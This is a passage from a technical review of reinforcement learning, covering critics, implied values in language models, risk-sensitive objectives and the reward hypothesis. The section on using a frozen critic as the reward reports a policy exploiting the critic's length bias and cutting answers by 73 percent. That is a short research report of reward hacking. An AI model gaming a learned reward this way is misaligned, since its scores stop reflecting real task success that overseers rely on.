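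The proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, with one more near the end of long answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average mathematics scores were 37.6 percent with ordinary PPO, 39.3 percent with GRPO and 45.6 percent with the new method. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 48.5, 47.9 and 50.5 percent.

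These gains are large for so small a change, but one of the paper's tests is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Using three random points per answer should also weaken the penalty and avoid most of the near-duplicates, yet this version scored 36.6, below ordinary PPO. The two mechanisms evidently don't fully explain why fixed positions help.

### A critic in place of the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the critic a much larger role. They trained a critic in the ordinary way on about 560,000 answers that a checker had marked, froze it, and continued training the policy with the critic's output as the only reward. This resembles conditioned reinforcement in animals.

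After 300 further steps, the model averaged 41.1 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8 percent for a model that still received the checker's marks. Both had started from 40.0 percent, so they had little room to differ. The paper describes the method as reward-free, but this applies only to the final stage, since the critic had learned entirely from the checker.

The policy also learned to exploit the critic's mistakes. The critic gave lower scores to longer answers even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on its raw scores cut its answers by 73 percent within 100 steps. Li, Li and colleagues therefore corrected the scores for length and converted them to pass or fail, after which training stayed stable. A critic that serves only as a baseline doesn't create this incentive, because errors in a baseline leave the average update unchanged.

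A critic can, however, score an answer before it is finished. When answers were cut off at 4,096 tokens, about half were incomplete, but the model trained with the critic's rewards still averaged 47.6 percent on validation problems, compared with 46.6 percent for the model trained with the checker. Its training took 264 GPU-hours instead of 327, not counting the critic's earlier training. With a cutoff of 1,024 tokens, the critic could barely tell good attempts at a problem from bad ones, and validation accuracy fell from 49 to 39 percent.

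### Where the results conflict

The table compares critics with group means at the batch sizes that different researchers used. The only generative or privileged critics it includes are those of Wei and colleagues, which saw reference solutions.

| Source | Task | Responses per update | Critic compared with group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Sudoku | 64 | behind |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Code prediction | 128 | slightly behind |
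| Venkatraman and colleagues | Reasoning puzzles | 128 | ahead |
| Hou and colleagues | Mathematics with tools | 128 | ahead by about 4 points |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | Mathematics, 4-billion model | 256 | behind by 1.7 |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | Mathematics, 8-billion model | 256 | ahead by 0.6 |
| Shan and colleagues | Mathematics | 256 | ahead by 0.9 |
| Wei and colleagues | Mathematics, α = 0.5 | 256 | ahead by 0.8 |
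| Wei and colleagues | Mathematics, α = 0.5 | 1,024 | behind by 0.2 |

Batch size explains the pattern within Wei and colleagues' experiments, where little else varied, but not the differences between papers. The Sudoku experiment had the smallest batch in the table and long, multi-turn answers, so a critic should have done especially well there, but it did worse than training without one. At 256 responses per update, a critic did better in some experiments and worse in others.

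The quality of the critic matters at least as much. Li, Yan and colleagues moved their 4-billion-parameter model from behind GRPO to well ahead of it by changing only where they trained the critic, and the reference solution had the same effect on Sudoku. Timing may matter too. Venkatraman and colleagues tried a baseline that starts as the group mean and shifts towards the critic as the critic's predictions improve. This baseline ended up giving the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, even though relying on the critic from the start had worked worst there. They suspect that the critic became useful only after its early errors had set the policy back.

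Most of these comparisons also give each method the same number of responses but not the same amount of computation. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, every run with a critic had two extra eight-GPU machines, which doubled the hardware for the reasoning puzzles. Some of the critics' leads might therefore shrink if GRPO could use the same resources to generate more responses.

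## Whether action values can be read back from a learned policy

An agent that stores only a policy might still contain values, if someone could work them out from its action probabilities. Hayden and Niv argue that this is impossible with an actor-critic learner. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Always taking the third action is optimal, as is always taking the fourth, so the actor's weights may end at 0, 0, 1, 0. You can't tell from these weights that the second action gives more juice than the first, or that the fourth gives as much as the third. Partway through training the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95, 0.2, which would make the fourth action look much closer in value to the second than to the third.

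Hayden and Niv chose these numbers as an illustration, and a learned policy doesn't have to favor one of the two tied actions. An agent that started with equal preferences and followed the exact policy gradient would give the third and fourth actions the same update every time and end with action probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. These probabilities preserve the tie, but the action values still can't be read back from them.

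A policy can lose information about action values gradually. Ghosh and colleagues describe an idealised REINFORCE that, for a policy stored as a table, multiplies each action's probability by its value and rescales. Suppose four actions have values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 3 and start with equal probabilities. After one step the probabilities are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 3/9, which match that ratio exactly. After ten steps they are about 0.000008, 0.009, 0.496 and 0.496. Someone who knew there had been ten steps could recover the original ratio by taking tenth roots of the ratios between these probabilities, but the final policy doesn't show how many steps produced it.

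### Adding a reward for randomness

The amounts survive if the agent has a reason to keep taking worse actions sometimes. Designers often supply one by adding an *entropy bonus* to the objective. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$, measures how random a policy is, and a weight $\tau$, the *temperature*, sets how much the randomness is worth. For a single choice, the agent then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_a Q_a - \tau \sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$$

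subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the slope for each action to zero gives $Q_a - \tau \log \pi_a = \tau + \lambda$. The right-hand side is the same for every action. Calling it $V$,

$$\pi_a = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_a - V}{\tau}\right), \qquad V = \tau \log \sum_b \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_b}{\tau}\right).$$

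Averaging $Q_a - \tau \log \pi_a$ over the policy shows that $V$ is the maximum of the expected reward plus the bonus. In the juice problem with $\tau = 1$, $V$ is about 3.92, which consists of 2.75 drops on average and a bonus of 1.17. The bonus makes $V$ larger than the reward from the best action.

| Drops | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.000000001 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.00002 |
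| 3 | 0.399 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.500 |

In the middle column, the logarithms of 0.147/0.054 and 0.399/0.147 are both 1, which matches the differences in drops. The policy doesn't determine the level of the rewards, because rewards of 101, 102, 103 and 103 would produce the same probabilities. It doesn't determine their unit either, unless one knows the temperature, because rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 6 with $\tau = 2$ would also produce them.

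Combining the actor with the critic can recover the missing level. If the critic stores $V = 3.92$, then adding $\log 0.054 = -2.92$ gives 1, the value of the first action. So Hayden and Niv's claim that action values can't be recovered from the actor or the critic is true of their example, but not of an optimal actor-critic agent with an entropy bonus and a known temperature.

The formula works at any temperature above zero, given the exact probabilities. Someone who only watches the agent choose has to estimate them, which is hard when an action is rare. At $\tau = 0.1$, the agent would take the one-drop action about once in a billion choices.

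### Reading values along a path

When choices follow one another, $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state, and both include the bonuses still to come. In the toy problem with $\tau = 1$, the optimal policy goes Right 93 percent of the time in S and Up 98 percent of the time in B. Nachum and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the rewards and log-probabilities along *any* path to the end then add up to the value of the starting state:

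$$V(s_0) = \sum_t \gamma^t \bigl[\,r_{t+1} - \tau \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigr].$$

| Path | Optimal policy | Half-and-half policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 2.69 = 3.69 | 1.69 |
| Right, Up | 0.07 + 0.9 × (4 + 0.02) = 3.69 | 4.92 |
| Right, Down | 0.07 + 0.9 × (0 + 4.02) = 3.69 | 1.32 |

Even the bad choice of Down gives the right answer, because its low probability makes up for the missing reward. So someone who has the policy, the temperature, the discount factor and the rewards along one path can recover the level of the values as well as the differences between them. The rewards are essential because adding 90 to the reward for Left and 100 to the rewards for Up and Down would leave the policy unchanged but raise $V(S)$ by 90.

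The half-and-half policy isn't optimal, and its three paths give different results. Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse: if a policy and a set of state values satisfy the one-step version of this relation for every state and action, both are optimal. One can therefore check whether values read from a policy are legitimate. The relation still holds in an environment with chance if we replace the next state's value with its average.

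One learning algorithm based on this relation adjusts a policy and a value function to reduce their disagreement along stretches of experience, including experience from earlier policies. In one version, a single network outputs action values $Q$, and the agent computes both its policy and its state values from them. This agent stores values even though it has no separate critic.

The recovered 3.69 is the policy's expected return of 3.36 plus a bonus of 0.33, so it is also not quite a value in the sense used so far.

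### When Q-learning and policy gradients make the same update

Nachum and colleagues' relation applies to policies that have finished learning. Ghosh and colleagues object that links between policy-gradient and value-based methods are often limited to the optimal policy and don't describe what happens during training. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) compare the updates themselves in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. *Soft* Q-learning adds the entropy bonus to Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithmic formula for $V$ above.

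The argument is short for a single choice. A soft Q-learner reduces the squared error $\tfrac12 (Q_a - r)^2$, where $r$ is the reward it received. Because its policy follows the exponential formula, $Q_a = V + \tau \log \pi_a$, and the average slope of the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\nabla V + \tau \nabla \log \pi_a)(V + \tau \log \pi_a - r)\bigr].$$

The part with $\nabla \log \pi_a$ equals $-\tau$ times the gradient of expected reward plus bonus. $V$ drops out of this part for the same reason a baseline does. The part with $\nabla V$ moves $V$ towards the average reward plus bonus. The Q-learner is therefore improving a policy and training a critic at the same time, though it stores only $Q$.

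The result holds only if the agent chooses actions with the exponential policy and learns from its current behaviour. The updates agree on average but can differ in any one sample. The policy-gradient agent must also count future bonuses in its return and weight the critic's error by $1/\tau$ relative to the policy update. At the usual temperature of 0.01, that weight is 100, whereas designers normally use about 0.5. In tests on Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that a weight of 100 made both methods unstable, so they rescaled the updates to match the usual setting.

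This equivalence is between soft Q-learning and a policy-gradient method that *has* a value function. REINFORCE without a critic has nothing corresponding to $V$, so the result doesn't show that such a learner implicitly stores action values. Schulman and colleagues describe the relation between the optimal policy and $Q$ as holding "up to an additive constant", and each state has its own constant. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) also limits its claim to learners trained to optimality, and treats ordinary Q-learning as the zero-temperature limit. In that limit the optimal policy keeps only the best actions, as in Hayden and Niv's example.

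Many policy-gradient agents use a simpler bonus, which rewards randomness in the current state but ignores how an action affects randomness later. If such an agent has a separate preference for every action in every state and its learning settles, the log ratios give differences in plain expected return. In the toy problem at $\tau = 1$, the difference between Right and Left would be 2.54, compared with 2.62 under the full bonus. What the number means therefore depends on which objective the agent learned from.

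### Language models as Q-functions

A language model chooses each token by applying a softmax to a list of scores called *logits*, so its policy already has the exponential form. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) concluded that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for *some* reward. This is equally true of an untrained network with random weights, so it is informative only when one knows what the model was optimised for. For example, if a trained actor in the juice problem had probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.997 and 0.001, reading them at $\tau = 1$ would put the third action 6.9 drops ahead of the fourth, even though both yield the same amount.

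Rafailov and colleagues were studying DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. Its objective penalises departures from a *reference* model, usually the model before this training. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ in place of the entropy bonus, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

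The right-hand side is the advantage of token $a$. The logits can't determine the absolute level of $Q$, since adding a constant to all of them changes the implied $Q$ but leaves the policy unchanged.

The evidence that trained models follow this pattern was suggestive. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a summary, changing a job offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The log ratios identified the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere. They also searched for high-probability summaries instead of generating just one, which should be equivalent to searching for high reward if the theory is right. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, so the implied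 values were at best reliable near the answers the model normally wrote.

### Training on implied values

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use the same idea to give a critic-free learner a value for every token. They define $V$ as the plain expected reward, without the penalty, which adds a correction to the formula: the average log ratio in the current state, known as the KL divergence. If the only reward is a final mark $R$ and there is no discounting, the implied value after $t$ tokens is

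$$V(s_t) = \bar{R} + \beta \sum_{k<t} \left[\log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} - \mathrm{KL}(s_k)\right].$$

The log ratios don't determine the starting value, so VIMPO estimates it with $\bar{R}$, the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. No reward remains after an answer ends, so the full sum should equal $R - \bar{R}$. VIMPO trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the sum and $R - \bar{R}$. It also uses each token's term in the sum as an advantage in a PPO update. This second update doesn't use the reward directly, and on its own it would only reinforce changes already made to the policy.

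On four mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5 percent with VIMPO and 37.4 percent with GRPO. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training marks at random, the model scored 35.9 percent with VIMPO and 32.2 percent with GRPO after 200 steps. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not compare VIMPO with a tuned critic.

Better scores don't show that the implied values are accurate, and the chosen $\beta$ of 0.0005 is a reason to doubt it. For a correct answer to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, the bracketed terms would have to add up to $0.75 / 0.0005 = 1{,}500$, or an average of 1.5 per token in a 1,000-token answer. But when the new policy is nearly certain of a token, the KL divergence almost cancels the log ratio and the term is close to zero. Kang and colleagues report that the policy's entropy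 fell quickly during training, so most terms were probably small, and the implied values are likely to change much less than the real chance of success. VIMPO can still work because it rescales the advantages before the PPO update, which then depends only on their relative sizes. A direct test would be to have the model continue many times from points within an answer, as Li, Yan and colleagues did when they checked ordinary critics.

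Much current training doesn't meet the conditions for reading action values back from the policy. Li, Yan and colleagues set the penalty for diverging from the reference model to zero, and so did Kang and colleagues in their GRPO runs. Without that penalty or an entropy bonus, no formula relates the size of a log ratio to an advantage.

The direction in which training changes an action's probability may still be informative about its value. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measures a token's value as the expected gain from choosing it instead of sampling an alternative from the policy. Tokens that critic-free training made more likely had higher values than tokens it made less likely, and the gap widened with more updates. The policy-gradient theorem would predict this, but the result compares groups of tokens and doesn't give the value of any single token.

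### Rock, paper, scissors

Sripada uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate his claim that an optimal policy conveys value. In this game, a learner ends up playing each move a third of the time. He grants that the learner's weights are not the values of the moves, but argues that they convey that playing this way maximises expected value.

The rock-paper-scissors example is slightly awkward, because playing each move a third of the time is best only in the sense that no opponent can exploit it. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent also plays each move a third of the time, every move is worth 0 on average, so always playing Rock is just as good as mixing. The best policy is to play Paper every time if the opponent plays Rock a little more often than the other two moves and plays those two equally often.

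If we accept that the equal mixture is optimal against the first opponent, we can infer that the three moves have the same value, because an optimal policy never uses a move that is worse than another. We can't infer what that value is. If the players also received a reward of 5 every round, each move would be worth 5 and the same policy would be optimal. We also can't infer how much worse other options are. Suppose the learner could also resign, for a reward of either −1 or −100. An optimal policy would never resign in either case, so we couldn't tell from the policy which reward applied.

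Without an entropy bonus, the policy lacks the magnitudes that Sripada's definition of a common currency requires. His reply is stronger with one. At $\tau = 1$, the optimal policy would resign about 11 percent of the time if resigning reduced value by 1 and practically never if it reduced value by 100, and the log ratios of the action probabilities would give the reduction in each case.

Even inferring from a policy which moves are best requires knowing that the policy is optimal. A player who repeated their most frequent past move could also end up playing Paper every time, whatever the opponent did.

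## Checking the objective: risk neutrality, additive reward and exponential discounting

All the methods so far, both value-based and policy-gradient, aim to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. Fox and Loewenstein's main thesis is that the need for value comes from this objective, not from the algorithm, because the quantity being maximised is itself a value. In the toy problem, $J$ is $V(S)$. On this view, swapping one algorithm for another can't remove value from a model of behaviour, though changing the objective might.

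The trace learner and the genetic algorithms described earlier raise $J$ without estimating a value function, so the thesis that an agent must represent value does not follow from the objective alone. Values are still unusually useful under the standard objective because they satisfy the Bellman equation. Fox and Loewenstein add that this equation rests on assumptions whose violations "preclude the existence of Value in the first place". To check that claim, we need to see where each assumption enters.

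### The Bellman equation line by line

For an agent with a fixed policy,

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(s) &= \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s] && (1)\\
&= \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s] && (2)\\
&= \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid s_t = s] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s] && (3)\\
&= \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid s_t = s] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, r_{t+1}, s_{t+1}] \mid s_t = s\bigr] && (4)\\
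&= \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s]. && (5)
\end{aligned}
$$

| Line | What it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the average return matters (risk neutrality) |
| 2 | Rewards add up, and every step of delay shrinks them by the same factor |
| 3 | The average of a sum is the sum of the averages |
| 4 | Averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once |
| 5 | The next state contains everything in the past that bears on later rewards, and the policy uses nothing else |

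Writing out the last average over actions, next states and rewards gives the equation in its earlier form. The next section examines line 5.

Lines 3 and 4 are facts about averages, so they add no assumptions, but they depend on the choice in line 1. If the objective were the median return instead, both lines would not generally hold. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that most risk measures lack the property in line 4, known as the tower property.

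The equation for the best policy replaces the average over actions with a maximum. This also assumes that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. When the objective is an expected sum of rewards, that follows from the other assumptions, because the rewards already received add the same amount to every option.

### When the total matters

Suppose a player reaches a final choice holding either 0 or 3 points, with equal probability. The player can take 2 more points for certain or toss a fair coin that wins 5 more or none. The toss adds 2.5 points on average, so a player who wants the highest expected total should toss in both cases. But suppose the player wins a prize only with a total of at least 5.

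| Points held | Chance of the prize with the sure 2 | Chance of the prize with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The player should now toss the coin with 0 points and take the sure 2 with 3 points, which wins the prize 75 percent of the time. If the state is just "the final choice", an agent that stores one $Q$ for each action can't learn this policy. Each action wins half the time, so both entries are 0.5. These averages are accurate, but they don't show how the better action depends on the player's current points. Always tossing, always taking the sure 2 and any fixed mixture of the two all win 50 percent of the time.

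Learning a policy directly doesn't help here. REINFORCE can use the prize as its only reward, without splitting it among the steps, but a policy that receives only the state as input also can't exceed 50 percent. Both kinds of agent need the state to include the points held. The table above then becomes an ordinary table of $Q$-values, with a reward of 1 when the total reaches 5.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop a general version of this remedy. They call the running total the agent's *stock*, and at each step they divide it by $\gamma$ to keep it comparable with the rewards still to come. They also built a deep reinforcement-learning agent that receives the stock as an input. By changing the initial stock, they got a single trained agent to finish games of Pong with various chosen scores. The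 stock adds a continuous variable to the state, so exact calculation takes a lot of computation even in small problems.

### Why exponential utility is an exception

One family of risk-sensitive objectives doesn't need the running total. An agent with *exponential utility* maximises

$$U_\beta(G) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr].$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious, a positive one makes it seek risk, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the formula approaches the plain average. If the agent already holds $c$ points, every option's exponential gains the same factor $e^{\beta c}$, which the logarithm turns into an added constant:

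$$U_\beta(c + G) = c + U_\beta(G).$$

At $\beta = -0.5$, the coin toss is worth 1.23 points to an agent that has no points yet, less than the sure 2. If the agent already has 3 points, the totals are 4.23 for the toss and 5 for the sure option. The agent takes the sure 2 in both cases and can ignore how many points it already has.

There is also a recursion, which *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) traces to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. For a problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting,

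$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta[r(s,a) + V(s')]}, \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ and $V$ also depend on how many steps remain. An agent can learn such numbers with a modified form of Q-learning. But they are not expected returns: the coin toss has an expected return of 2.5, and this agent would store 1.23. A researcher who looked only for signals that track expected return could miss the agent's values.

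Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for finite episodes without discounting, exponential utility is the only continuous objective that this kind of backward calculation can optimise exactly, apart from rescalings that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The plain average is a special case of exponential utility. Continuous here means that small changes in the distribution of returns cause only small changes in the score. The limit applies even to an agent that stores the whole distribution of returns for every action.

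Their proof requires that the agent's preference between two options not reverse when the same reward is added to both, which rules out the prize for reaching 5 points. It also must not reverse when both are mixed with the same third possibility, which rules out the median. For example, a 60 percent chance of 3 points has a median of 3 and so beats a sure 2. If the agent gets its chosen option only 60 percent of the time and otherwise gets nothing, the preference reverses, because the sure 2 becomes a 60 percent chance of 2, with a median of 2, while the other option becomes a 36 percent chance of 3, with a median of 0.

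Discounting removes the exception because rewards from step $t$ onwards enter the total as $\gamma^t G_t$, so the agent treats them as if its risk parameter were $\beta\gamma^t$. A cautious agent therefore becomes less cautious as the episode goes on, and its best policy depends on the time elapsed. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) found no earlier tabular algorithm that learns the best policy among those that ignore elapsed time.

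People who manage risk usually prefer other measures, such as the chance of falling below a threshold or *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a given worst fraction of outcomes. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, approximate these by computing the best exponential-utility policy for every $\beta$ and choosing among the results. This is feasible because the best policy changes at only finitely many values of $\beta$. The link is the bound

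$$\Pr(G \le T) \le e^{-\beta T}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr] \quad \text{for } \beta < 0.$$

However, the approximation can yield a policy much worse than the best one. In the game with the prize, no policy on the list depends on how many points the agent holds, so none wins more than half the time.

An agent can also avoid recursion, as in deep hedging, the finance method described earlier, which trains a policy on a risk measure of the final hedging error. Godin explains that for CVaR the software combines derivatives from only the worst simulated paths in each batch. This supports one part of Fox and Loewenstein's thesis, since changing the objective can remove the reason to compute expected returns. However, the policy still needs any information about past gains and losses that affects the best choice.

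### Discounting that changes with the date

Line 2 also assumes that each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Suppose an agent instead gives a reward $t$ days away the weight $1/(1+t)$, a form of *hyperbolic* discounting. It can have either a reward of 5 on day 10 or a reward of 8 on day 12.

| Weight | Judged on | 5 on day 10 | 8 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1+t)$ | day 0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
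| $1/(1+t)$ | day 10 | 5 | 2.67 |
| $0.9^t$ | day 0 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| $0.9^t$ | day 10 | 5 | 6.48 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 8 but comes to prefer the 5 between day 7 and day 8. With exponential weights, the 8 is worth about 1.3 times as much as the 5 on every day up to day 10, so the preference never reverses.

The hyperbolic agent still has an expected weighted sum of rewards on each day. For a fixed policy, one can even build it from ordinary values, because

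$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

An agent could learn a value function for each of many discount factors and average them. If the task never ends, the resulting sum of discounted rewards may be infinite, since $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. A steady reward of 1 per day would then have no finite value, and Fox and Loewenstein's claim is literally true in this case.

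In a finite task, the recursion fails because the weights are multiplied by $\tfrac12$, then $\tfrac23$, then $\tfrac34$, so no single $\gamma$ connects today's value to tomorrow's. If the agent counts the days since the start, it can use the factor $(1+t)/(2+t)$ on day $t$, and the recursion works again. That agent waits for the 8 because it still applies the day-0 weights on day 10. An agent that restarted the count on day 10 would take the 5. A researcher who models such an animal has to decide whether to measure value from day 0 or from the current day, and the two choices lead to different predictions of its behaviour.

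### The discount factor missing from common code

Many policy-gradient agents don't follow the gradient of the standard objective even when their designers state it, because common implementations drop the factor $\gamma^t$, as Fox and Loewenstein's version of REINFORCE does. In the toy problem under the half-and-half policy, the result is a mixture of two objectives:

| Average update | Right in S | Up in B |
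|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Common implementation | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the common update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. The toy problem illustrates their argument. If the updates were the gradient of a single function, a small increase in the preference for Up would change the update for Right at the same rate as a small increase in the preference for Right would change the update for Up. With the factor missing, the two rates are 0.225 and 0.25.

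This is harmless in the toy problem, where each update still points the right way, but it can be disastrous when one parameter controls several states. In one of Nota and Thomas's examples, a single parameter sets the probability of the same action in every state, and $\gamma$ is 0, so the discounted return is just the first reward. The action earns 1 instead of −1 in the first state. In the second state it earns −2 instead of 2, but leads to a later reward of 100 instead of −100. The action is therefore better on both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. Yet the common update gives the second state full weight while leaving out the later reward, so the agent learns to avoid the action and ends up with the worst possible policy on both objectives.

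Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including A2C and PPO. Every one left out the factor, and only one of the original papers mentioned doing so. Their theorem covers the plain update, summed over an episode and using data from the current policy, so it doesn't directly apply to every complete algorithm they reviewed. It also doesn't apply when $\gamma$ is 1, the usual setting for language models. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient, with a bias at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. This helps explain why a discount factor close to 1 often works, though Nota and Thomas regard why these methods succeed in practice as an open question.

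These agents are a difficult case for Fox and Loewenstein's thesis. An agent that uses the common update may not be following the gradient of any objective, but the update still multiplies each step by an estimate of return, so the agent's use of value comes from the algorithm.

### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Some goals concern how often an agent does things, not what it earns each time. An explorer might try to visit all places equally often, and an imitator might try to match a demonstrator's pattern of behaviour. Let

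$$d(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

be the discounted frequency with which the agent takes each action in each state. The standard objective is a weighted sum of these frequencies, $J = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. A *general utility* replaces the weighted sum with some other function $F(d)$.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, write that the Bellman equation fails for such goals and that the value function is "not even well defined". But value comes back in their solution. By the chain rule, the slope of $F$ is

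$$\nabla F(d) = \sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\,\nabla d(s,a), \qquad z(s,a) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}.$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient for an agent whose reward is $z$, held fixed during the update. Estimating $d$ directly would be slow in a large problem, so Zhang and colleagues find $z$ by solving an optimisation problem instead. This optimisation uses the value of the current policy under $z$ and its policy gradient, which they estimate using $Q$-values for $z$.

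Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms in each episode and is trained to maximize the entropy of its visits. If it enters the left room 80 percent of the time, the temporary reward $z = -\log d - 1$ is −0.78 for the left room and 0.61 for the right. The policy gradient therefore makes the right room more likely. The two rewards converge as the visits even out, and the updates stop when each room gets half the visits.

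Fox and Loewenstein cite this work as evidence that policy gradients still apply whenever an agent can judge how successful a whole trajectory was. That fits the game with the prize better than the two rooms, because a single visit to one room has no entropy to judge. The agent needs information about many episodes before it can score any of them.

Value-based methods can use temporary rewards too. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game between two algorithms. One sets the rewards based on the agent's average behaviour so far, and the other finds a good policy for those rewards. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, including Q-learning, can fill the second role. In the example, the Q-learner goes to whichever room it has visited less, and then the rewards change. Each policy along the way may be deterministic, but their average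 approaches an even split between the rooms.

No single fixed reward would make the agent mix between the rooms. If the reward were higher for one room, the agent would always go there, and if it were the same for both, always going left would be as good as mixing. Zahavy and colleagues prove that some goals of this kind have no equivalent fixed reward. The agent can therefore hold an ordinary table of action values at every stage, but each table is valid only for that stage's reward.

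### The case for the standard objective

The standard objective can be defended on grounds other than convenience. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences make this true. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

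Four of their five axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. *Completeness* requires that the agent rank any two options or be indifferent between them, and *transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their ranking unchanged. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. Together these axioms guarantee a utility $u$ whose average ranks the options. One could then define the reward for a step as the change in $u$, but that reward might depend on the agent's entire past.

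The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. It requires that adding the same step $x$ to the front of two histories multiply the difference between them by a number $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are rewards and discounts such that

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h),$$

where $x \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $x$ in front. This is line 2 of the derivation, but with a discount that may vary from step to step.

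The game with the prize violates the fifth axiom. With no points, the sure 2 is worse than the coin by 0.5. With 3 points first, it is better by 0.5, so $\gamma(x)$ would have to be −1. A cautious agent with exponential utility fits the theorem if its rewards are never negative. Setting $u = 1 - e^{\beta G}$ ranks its options correctly, and

$$u(x \cdot h) = \bigl(1 - e^{\beta r}\bigr) + e^{\beta r}\,u(h).$$

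The agent therefore also maximises an ordinary expected return, with $1 - e^{\beta r}$ as the reward and $e^{\beta r}$ as the discount. So whether an agent is risk-neutral depends partly on which numbers the researcher counts as its rewards.

Hard constraints violate independence. Suppose an agent wants the most reward while keeping its expected cost at 1 or less. Option A gives a reward of 1 at no cost, and option B gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 2, so the agent has to choose A. If each option instead comes up only half the time, with nothing otherwise, B's expected cost falls to 1, and the agent chooses B because its expected reward is three times A's. The explorer also violates independence, because it is indifferent between the two rooms but prefers a mixture to either.

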